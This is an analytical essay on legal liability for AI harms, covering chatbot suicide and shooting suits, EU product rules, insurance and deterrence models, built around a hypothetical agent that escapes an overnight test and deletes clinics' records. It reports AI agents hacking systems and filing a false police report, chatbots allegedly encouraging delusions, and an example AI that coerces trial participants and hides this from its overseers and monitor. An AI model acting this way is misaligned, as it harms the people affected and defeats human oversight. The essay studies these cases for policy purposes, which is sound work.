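The dental clinics can sue Larkmoor regardless of what its website says, but they have to prove different facts than investors or the FTC would, and some of these are harder to prove than you might expect from the accident. Larkmoor's options also change, because rewording its website won't restore the patient records. It can take more care, do less, buy insurance, move the danger into another company, avoid learning about the danger, or ask legislators for protection.

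### Duty, breach and loss

In a negligence case, the clinics must show that Larkmoor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss for which the law allows damages.

American courts treat common practice only as evidence of what was reasonable. Larkmoor's natural defence on breach, that its rivals don't watch their overnight tests either, is therefore weak. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the owner was still negligent because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. If a court thought an escape was likely and damaging enough to justify spending $2 million a year on watching the overnight tests, Larkmoor would be in breach even though its rivals don't watch theirs.

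The clinics may have more trouble with the kind of loss they suffered. Courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial losses, partly because one accident can cost thousands of businesses a day's trade. They award damages more readily for injuries and damaged property. It is unsettled whether wiped data counts as damaged property, so the clinics would have a simpler case if the agent had also physically damaged a computer.

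Duty is hardest to establish when someone else commits the violence. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others, and victims and relatives allege that ChatGPT helped him. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one woman's suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. Another survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

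American law generally does not require anyone to prevent a stranger's crime, with some exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The comparison to a chatbot company is loose, because the company has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical relationship with any of them, but its software can read every conversation. A court would probably care a great deal about what the user typed, since a question that names a building and a time gives the company much more to act on than a question about how a gun works.

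### Whether a chatbot is a defective product

Product liability shifts attention from the company's conduct to its product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI already had technology that could block a conversation when users asked for copyrighted material, and chose not to use it when users discussed self-harm. If proven, this would help the parents' case because plaintiffs in design cases usually want to show that a safer design was available.

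In California, plaintiffs can prove a design defect in two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) identifies as an argument in the Raine case. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second route probably suits AI cases better, because few people have settled expectations of how a chatbot should behave after months of conversation with somebody in crisis, and the company holds most of the evidence about what other designs would have cost.

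A court must first accept that the chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to pick and eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, though it suggested that software might be different if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot has features of both, since it is software that produces sentences.

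The leading ruling so far concerns Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued it, its founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025, the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the product liability claims, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Futurism reported. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, calls the decision "truly historic". The ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered it.

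Plaintiffs have since brought similar claims against OpenAI. One of them, Michael Lines, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 after weeks in which, he alleges, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* on his behalf includes design and failure-to-warn claims, each under both strict liability and negligence. It describes features that allegedly made the model dangerous for him, such as mirroring a user's mood and ending replies with questions that kept him talking. This approach follows from Conway's distinction, because a claim about how software keeps users engaged looks more like a product claim than a claim about a particular sentence does.

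The OpenAI cases have so far produced rulings about where judges should hear them.

| Suit | Harm alleged | Latest known ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old's suicide | May 2025: product liability claims may proceed; later settled |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, including Raine's | Suicides, delusions and other psychological harm | February 2026: one San Francisco court will manage the cases together |
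| Lyons v. OpenAI | A man's suicide after he killed his mother | April 2026: the federal case need not wait for a state case about the mother |
| Florida State University suits | Deaths and injuries in a shooting | None found on OpenAI's motion to dismiss |

The February coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that private plaintiffs filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the others. One of the four concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came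 up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is defective.

### Causation through a person's choices

Nobody made a decision between Larkmoor's overnight test and the loss of the clinics' records, but in the chatbot cases a person nearly always made one between the chatbot's output and the harm. Courts once tended to treat suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. Many now ask whether the suicide was foreseeable, or whether the defendant helped cause the state of mind that led to it.

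In its reply to the Raine family, OpenAI mainly disputed causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. In California, the family generally has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death, not that it was the sole cause. But many of the people a chatbot is most likely to harm were already unwell, which gives the company an alternative explanation in almost every case.

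Both sides have unusually good records of what happened, since the chat logs preserve every message and when it was sent. But the logs can't show what the user would have done if the model had written something else, so the parties will probably need testimony from psychiatrists, and perhaps data on how other users fared with different versions of the model.

The Stein-Erik Soelberg case involves two kinds of victim, because he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Daily Journal (2026) explains that a suit in state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, while Lyons, the federal suit brought for his estate, concerns his own. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg misused the product, but it can't argue that Adams did. Her family faces a different problem, since a crime like Soelberg's can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility unless it was foreseeable. The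 Florida State University plaintiffs face the same problem. The federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to let the state court go first. In a passage quoted by the estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, he noted that federal courts frequently handle negligence and product liability questions about new technology.

*Catastrophic Liability* proposes a firmer rule, based on nuclear power. A nuclear operator remains liable for harm that a third party causes if the operator's security was inadequate, and the paper suggests holding AI companies responsible for misuse in a similar way. That would help the shooting victims, but it goes well beyond current law. A nuclear plant has a fence and few likely intruders, whereas a chatbot is useful because almost anyone can ask it almost anything.

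### Speech as a defence

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Conway declined to accept this at such an early stage, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She left the question open, and a later court may well accept the argument, since users at least have a recognised right to receive information.

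Speakers protected by the First Amendment can still be liable for some harms. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The Fourth Circuit let the suit proceed, but the publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals, and no AI developer would concede that. A widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting now argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

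Developers may also have a defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence fits chatbots poorly because the model writes the reply itself. None of these defences would help Larkmoor, because its agent deleted files rather than expressing an opinion.

### Danger to the public at large

A public nuisance claim doesn't require an injured customer or a defective product, which makes it attractive when the feared harm is enormous and hasn't happened yet. The interference with a public right must be both substantial and unreasonable, and courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond cases such as blocked roads and polluted rivers.

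California is among the states more receptive to nuisance claims. In 2017 its Court of Appeal held three companies liable for having promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, by contrast, threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Even in California, though, an appeals court refused to revive four school districts' nuisance and negligence claims against social media companies over children's mental health, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports.

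The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers on 12 November 2026 rely on nuisance law indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that some other law forbids, and the nonprofits argue that the companies' practices amount to a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, lists the five practices they object to: deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, letting AI systems improve themselves, and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want an order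 barring further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

The hacking claim looks like the strongest of the five because it concerns things that have already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs list agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. In the superintelligence claim, the plaintiffs ask a judge to stop lawful research because of a future harm whose probability experts dispute. Judges sometimes act before a nuisance occurs, but they usually want the harm to be close to certain, and they may doubt that one trial court should settle national policy on AI.

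The nonprofits also have to show that they themselves lost money or property. They may be able to, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is challenging. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide damages in any case, so the clinics would have to seek compensation another way.

State attorneys general can avoid much of this trouble by alleging deception. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, and according to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states cite suicides and violence as evidence that those claims were untrue, and don't have to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death. Only Iowa's suit adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, which is the charge closest to what Larkmoor did.

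### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of business.

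Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health and the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Judges deciding whether a product was defective can consider how it learns after release and whether it met cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software through updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduced, or for failing to supply a security update.

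The rules on evidence may matter most for AI. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, causation, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. A European family in the Raines' position could therefore rely on these presumptions where an American family would have to pay experts. The company can rebut the presumptions, so OpenAI could still argue that earlier illness explained the death.

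Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time, though member states may remove this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so skipping tests does not help a developer qualify.

The directive would not help Larkmoor's clinics, even if they were in Lyon, because only individuals can claim under it and the records were professional data. Larkmoor would also have a complete defence because the agent escaped from an internal test of a model it had not yet placed on the market. The directive largely excludes accidents inside laboratories, which are one of the main worries about frontier AI. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease negligence claims, but abandoned it in early 2025.

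### More care, or less of the activity

Lawmakers hope that developers facing liability will take more care. Some appear to have done so. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about improving how ChatGPT blocks content and helps users reach emergency services. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after Garcia and other parents sued. But both companies also faced bad publicity and hostile legislators, so it is hard to say how much the threat of damages contributed.

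Medicine offers better evidence, because American states change their malpractice laws at different times. Zabinski and Black, in *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They compared how often hospital patients suffered certain avoidable complications there and in states whose laws did not change. Safety gradually worsened in the states with caps, which suggests that the threat of larger awards had made hospitals more careful.

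Frakes and Gruber reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment in American military hospitals, but their families could, and so could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. The researchers compared these groups and also studied what happened when hospitals on military bases closed and some patients had to go elsewhere. Immunity from suits appeared to reduce inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health. At least some of the extra care doctors provide when they can be sued therefore seems to protect the doctor more than the patient.

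AI developers could make the same mistake. A chatbot that gives a crisis hotline number whenever anyone mentions sadness creates a good record for its developer to show in court, but it may help very few people. For Larkmoor, having a person watch the overnight tests is both legally prudent and useful, since that person can stop an agent.

Strict liability gives a company an additional reason to do less of something dangerous, because extra care doesn't excuse it from paying for harm. Larkmoor might run only half as many risky tests. Whether this is good depends on which tests it cancels. If they would have exposed a dangerous model before release, the public may be no safer, even though the clinics are.

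A company's withdrawal can also hurt people unconnected to the original accident. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical maker DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily on lawyers, and it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that innovation in implants fell substantially. Companies that supply chips or data to AI developers could also withdraw if plaintiffs sue them after a small developer collapses.

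### Insurance and thinly funded companies

Larkmoor could buy insurance against damage it could not afford to pay for. A good insurer would ask whether anyone watches the tests at night and charge more if nobody does. This works only if insurers understand the risk and are willing and able to cover it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that all insurers combined might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

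Compulsory cover can still improve safety for smaller accidents. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee, against the cost of cleaning up their wells. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) compares the industry before and after the change. About 6% of producers left the market almost immediately, mostly small companies that tended to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of the companies that remained, oil production fell by about 4%, and environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, improved sharply. Those companies had evidently been taking risks because bankruptcy would have spared them most of the cost.

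A large company can try to avoid liability by putting its riskiest work in a small one. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins examined whether American companies had done this as suits over long-term illnesses became more common. They measured how hazardous each industry was by its workers' exposure to carcinogens, and looked at how the number of small companies changed between 1967 and 1980. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small companies by about 20%. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because new workplace and environmental regulations arrived in the same period and may have favoured small companies for reasons unrelated to liability.

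Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) has a stronger design. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. The decision changed little in parts of the country where lower courts already protected parent companies, so Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' factories there with factories whose parents had gained protection. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the factories whose parents had gained protection, although production had not increased. The companies had apparently spent less on equipment that reduces pollution.

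The lesson carries over to AI fairly directly, though the size of the effect may not. Larkmoor could set up Larkmoor Testing LLC with $1 million in the bank, rent it computing power by the hour, and have it run the overnight tests. If an agent escaped, the clinics would be suing a company with little money to pay them. Frontier developers would find this harder to do than chemical companies did. The model is valuable, and a parent that lends it to a subsidiary and directs the tests may still be liable for its own conduct under *Bestfoods*. A listed parent would also have to explain the arrangement to its investors.

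Plaintiffs anticipate the problem by suing everyone they can. Lines sued three OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, its chief executive, who allegedly overruled his own safety team to release GPT-4o early. His complaint gives a separate reason for suing each entity: one set the safety mission, another built and sold the model, and the third owned the technology.

### Avoiding knowledge

Tests and memos can prove that a company knew about a danger. The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when the car was hit from behind. The plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that it had known about the problem and sold the car anyway. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. If Ford had never run the tests, the punitive claim would have been much weaker.

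Juries may punish a company for weighing a risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi had almost 500 people eligible for jury service read short scenarios about a company that had sold a product with a known danger. These mock jurors were harsher on companies that had carefully compared the cost of a fix with the lives it would save. When a company placed a higher value on each life, which ought to count in its favour, they tended to award more in damages. The participants heard no lawyers and did not deliberate, so real juries may behave differently. But companies' lawyers read such studies, and the obvious advice for them to give is to put less in writing.

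*Catastrophic Liability* describes how this can become a habit. It cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, so that serious problems persisted while formal procedures appeared to be in order. The Japanese case had more to do with regulation than with fear of damages, but Larkmoor's managers could behave in the same way, for example by agreeing that nobody needs a report on how many tests run unwatched.

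Ignorance is only a partial defence. A developer can be negligent for missing a danger that a reasonable developer would have found, and under strict liability what the company knew hardly matters. Ignorance protects Larkmoor mainly against punitive damages, which in California require proof of at least conscious disregard. It also makes an ordinary claim more expensive to prove, since the clinics would have to show what the danger was without internal documents. A company is usually free not to create such records, though destroying them once a suit is likely is usually illegal.

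### Asking for immunity

A company can also ask legislators to limit its liability. In 1998, after the Teflon suppliers withdrew, Congress passed a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most suits over the finished implant. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what America's nuclear industry must pay after an accident at roughly the amount of insurance available to it. Victims can therefore be sure of some compensation quickly, but *Catastrophic Liability* points out that capping liability does not reduce the damage an accident could do.

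AI developers could make the same bargain, and Illinois's SB 3444 would have offered them one. Immunity has some merit if it requires the company to take precautions that somebody can check. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests combining a liability cap with federal certification of safety practices. If a company can qualify just by publishing a plan, it can write an undemanding one and lose most of its incentive to prevent the harm.

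### When executives' warnings become evidence

The nonprofits' complaint relies largely on what frontier developers have openly said about their fears. It quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's comparison of AI development with "summoning the demon", and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on risks that could "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits argue from these statements that the companies know their systems are dangerous and that no reliable way to control them exists.

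American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a defendant's own statements against it. The quotations help most with proving foreseeability, since a developer whose chief executive has estimated the probability of a catastrophe can hardly argue that nobody could have imagined one. The quotations are less useful for proving that a particular model is dangerous. Altman made his prediction before OpenAI existed, and Amodei's figure covers the future of AI generally, including whatever competitors and governments do. A court could accept that all the quotations are sincere and still find that they are weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT as sold in 2026.

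Quotations about a specific product are more damaging to its developer. Lines's complaint includes two about GPT-4o, the model he was using. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and an employee said "We basically failed at the process" of testing it.

The law requires some of this candour. Anthropic's warning about insurance comes from the registration statement for its share sale, where leaving out a required fact can make a company strictly liable to investors. The company gave the warning to avoid liability for false statements, and within days the nonprofits were quoting it to establish liability for harms. Larkmoor's chief executive risks a deception case if she reassures people about the overnight tests, but if she says that the tests frighten her, the clinics' lawyers will quote her to the jury. Both kinds of liability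 therefore give her a reason to stay silent when no law requires her to speak.

The law does protect some kinds of openness. In negligence cases, courts generally won't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was careless, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs. Congress also bars parties in damages suits from using the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. No similar rule covers an AI executive who warns about a future accident.

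### When a safety record protects a developer

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It relies mainly on nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that keeping good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to obtain. The paper also argues that documentation rules in aviation made liability more predictable without stifling innovation. The opinions of judges and insurers are useful evidence, but they don't show how often good records have helped companies in court.

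In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. Malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan at the time, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. Still, the hospitals admitted far more than their lawyers would once have advised, and lawsuits did not increase.

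The hospitals told people about the errors and also paid them, and most of the errors were limited and already over. Candour and record-keeping seem to protect a company when it can fix the problem and does. Suppose an engineer at Larkmoor writes on 3 March that nobody watches a third of the tests, and by 20 March the company has hired two people to watch them. If an agent still escapes in July, those documents would be Larkmoor's best evidence that it took reasonable care. If Larkmoor had not acted on the memo, it would be the clinics' best evidence against the company and might also expose it to punitive damages.

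Under strict liability, the same records help Larkmoor less because reasonable care isn't a defence, though they may still help it avoid punitive damages and lower its insurance premiums. They help least with dangers that nobody knows how to fix. A developer that documents its failure to find a reliable way to control its models is being honest and diligent, but it also gives plaintiffs material for a complaint like the nonprofits'. It could reduce that risk by holding back the model until it finds a way, but few developers will want to do that while competitors keep releasing theirs.

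Developers that already intend to act on what they find therefore have the most reason to keep records. A developer that has decided against spending $2 million on overnight staff has a reason not to ask for the memo. Larger damages could strengthen that reason, but they could also strengthen the case for hiring the staff. SB 53 makes it somewhat harder for large frontier developers to stay ignorant, because they have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but they still choose most of the tests.

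## Estimating how much each kind of penalty deters

Larkmoor's decision to pay for safer tests depends partly on what it would lose by not paying. A small model can show how each kind of liability changes that loss. All the figures are invented, and nobody could measure some of them well even for a real company, so the totals matter less than which rule changes would alter Larkmoor's decision.

Suppose watching the overnight tests no longer seems enough, and an engineer proposes a sealed test facility that would cost $20 million a year.

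### Lying, saying nothing or building the facility

Under a false-statement rule, Larkmoor has three options. It can build the facility, at a cost of c. It can claim to have one without building it, which costs pF on average, where p is the yearly chance of getting caught and F is the fine. Or it can make no testable claim about its tests and lose b, the profit from customers who wanted one. If Larkmoor's managers care only about money, they will choose the option with the smallest of c, pF and b.

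Let c be $20 million and p be 0.5.

| Fine (F) | Lost custom (b) | Average cost of lying (pF) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $0.5 million | Lie |
| $100 million | $5 million | $50 million | Say nothing |
| $100 million | $60 million | $50 million | Build the facility for $20 million |

A fine 100 times larger would stop Larkmoor from lying, but only by getting it to delete the claim. Any fine above $10 million has this effect when b is $5 million, so raising it to $10 billion would achieve nothing more.

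Demanding customers aren't enough by themselves either. If they are worth $60 million but the fine is still $1 million, Larkmoor lies to them. It builds the facility only if lying and silence would each cost it more than $20 million. Here, that requires a fine above $40 million and more than $20 million of profit at stake.

Larger fines alone therefore lead developers to say nothing instead of lying, which fits the evidence that companies disclose less after investors sue them. To get the facility built, a legislator also has to penalize silence, for instance by having government departments refuse to buy a model unless its developer makes a specific claim about how it tests the model.

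A 50% chance of getting caught is also an optimistic assumption, given how little outsiders can see. If the chance is 2%, a $100 million fine costs a liar only $2 million on average. That is less than the $5 million Larkmoor gains by lying (b), so it would lie again. Rewards for insiders who report lies matter because they raise the chance of getting caught (p), which a larger fine doesn't do.

### Paying for the accident

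Now suppose harm liability replaces the false-statement rule, and the facility would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. On average it would prevent $50 million of harm a year for $20 million, so the public should want it. Suppose also that courts would award victims 80% of whatever they could collect from Larkmoor.

If Larkmoor has $10 billion in assets, victims can collect at most $10 billion, and courts would award $8 billion. Cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points then saves Larkmoor $8 million a year, so it doesn't spend $20 million on the facility. If Larkmoor has $100 billion, it can pay for the whole accident. Courts would award $40 billion and the facility would save $40 million a year, so Larkmoor builds it. The decision changes at $25 billion in assets.

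The danger is the same in both cases, but the smaller developer is largely judgment-proof, as Texas's smaller oil producers were before the state made them post bonds.

The two kinds of liability can also work together. Suppose the $10 billion developer faces both, with a $100 million fine for lying and $15 million of profit that depends on a specific safety claim. The facility saves $8 million in expected damages and lets the company earn the $15 million honestly. The combined benefit of $23 million is enough for the company to build it, though neither rule would have been enough alone.

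### How far to trust the figures

The 80% award assumes that victims can nearly always prove what caused the accident. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). If courts assigned Larkmoor the same share of the $50 billion because a malicious user had contributed, the facility would save even the richer developer only $16.5 million a year, so that developer would decline the facility.

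Delay also weakens harm liability. The crash in that case happened in April 2019. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* notes that the victims' side sued two years later. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, damages due in seven years count for about half as much today. The richer developer's $40 million saving would then shrink to $20.5 million, which is barely enough for it to build.

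Reputation can strengthen either kind of liability, though not always usefully. If customers would leave Larkmoor when they learned of a lie, the threat of losing them would work like a larger fine and would also encourage silence. A reputation for safety helps more if customers demand evidence beforehand, since that raises b. Losing customers after a small accident may cost Larkmoor more than any court would award, but it adds no further loss if the accident has already bankrupted the company.

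The model also treats a company as a single person. A chief executive who expects to leave in three years won't pay a judgment due in seven, and may earn a bonus for growth in the meantime. TechSpot reports that one milestone in Elon Musk's pay award at Tesla is 10 million active subscriptions to the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. This gives Musk a personal reason to promote the software, regardless of what shareholders might later owe. Penalizing the person who signs a false certificate can partly correct for such incentives, but only for false statements.

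The 0.1 percentage points is the least reliable figure, because the accident has never happened. If Larkmoor's managers believe the facility would reduce the risk by only 0.01 points, the richer developer expects it to save $4 million and declines. They may be wrong, but there are no past accidents to check their estimate against. The people most confident that a dangerous technology is safe are also probably the most likely to build it.

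### When to prefer regulation

A regulator could order Larkmoor to build the facility instead of relying on liability. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between regulation and liability should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims might never sue, and what each system costs to run.

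If companies know more about their risks than regulators do, that favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest precaution itself. Frontier developers do generally know more about their models than any government does. But if they can't pay for a disaster, or expect nobody to trace it to them, they have little reason to use that knowledge, and regulation looks better. The $10 billion developer couldn't pay in full. The chance of escaping a suit depends more on the kind of harm. Larkmoor's dental clinics would soon know whom to sue, but the victims of an epidemic might never learn that somebody had used a model to design the pathogen.

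Running costs usually favour liability because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while inspectors need salaries every year. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are few companies to inspect. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, also cites the small number of models as a point in favour of its scheme. Under that scheme, modelled on US aircraft certification, a developer would need permission to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and experiments, which the developer would have to pass before releasing the model.

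According to the proposal itself, the main difficulties would include writing a comprehensive list and finding experiments that reliably demonstrate each item. Aircraft inspectors have decades of crashes to learn from. A regulator that required the $20 million facility today might find next year that agents could escape from it, or that a $2 million alternative worked better.

Neither regulation nor liability is clearly better than the other in Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). Regulators get the level of precaution wrong because they lack perfect information, and companies take too little care under liability because they may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator could require precautions that are clearly worthwhile for every frontier developer, and liability could give the riskiest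 developers a reason to do more. The required precautions are especially important for the small developer in the model, because the threat of damages has so little effect on it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way to govern AI. He accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. He proposes making the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it was risking such a disaster. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which are awards beyond what the victims lost.

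In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

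The idea helps in the model if near misses are common enough. The $10 billion developer would have to face another $12 million a year in expected costs before the facility was worth building. If it has a near miss about once every 20 years, and the facility would prevent them all, punitive damages of $240 million each time would be enough. If near misses come only once in 1,000 years, each award would have to be $12 billion, which is more than the company owns. Weil acknowledges that his approach works poorly where such "warning shots" are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to expect them to be unlikely.

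Current law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer may have shown neither. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures could remove that requirement, but they couldn't remove the limits in the federal Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that when ordinary damages are substantial, punitive damages should perhaps only equal them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) relies on that passage to attack a punitive award of almost five times Tesla's share of the victims' losses, a much lower ratio than the 200 to one in Weil's example.

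A second Supreme Court decision, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), may be a bigger problem for Weil. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who aren't part of the case, and that describes nearly everyone at risk in the catastrophe Weil imagines. A legislature might have more success with a civil penalty, collected by the government, for creating the risk.

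Estimating a 0.2% chance is also difficult. Weil replies that regulators need such estimates too, and have to make them before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how a system failed. He told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't systematically biased in one direction. But they may well be, and the Chamber cites work by Viscusi on hindsight bias, which makes jurors overestimate how foreseeable an accident was. Expert witnesses might reduce that bias, but each side would pay its own.

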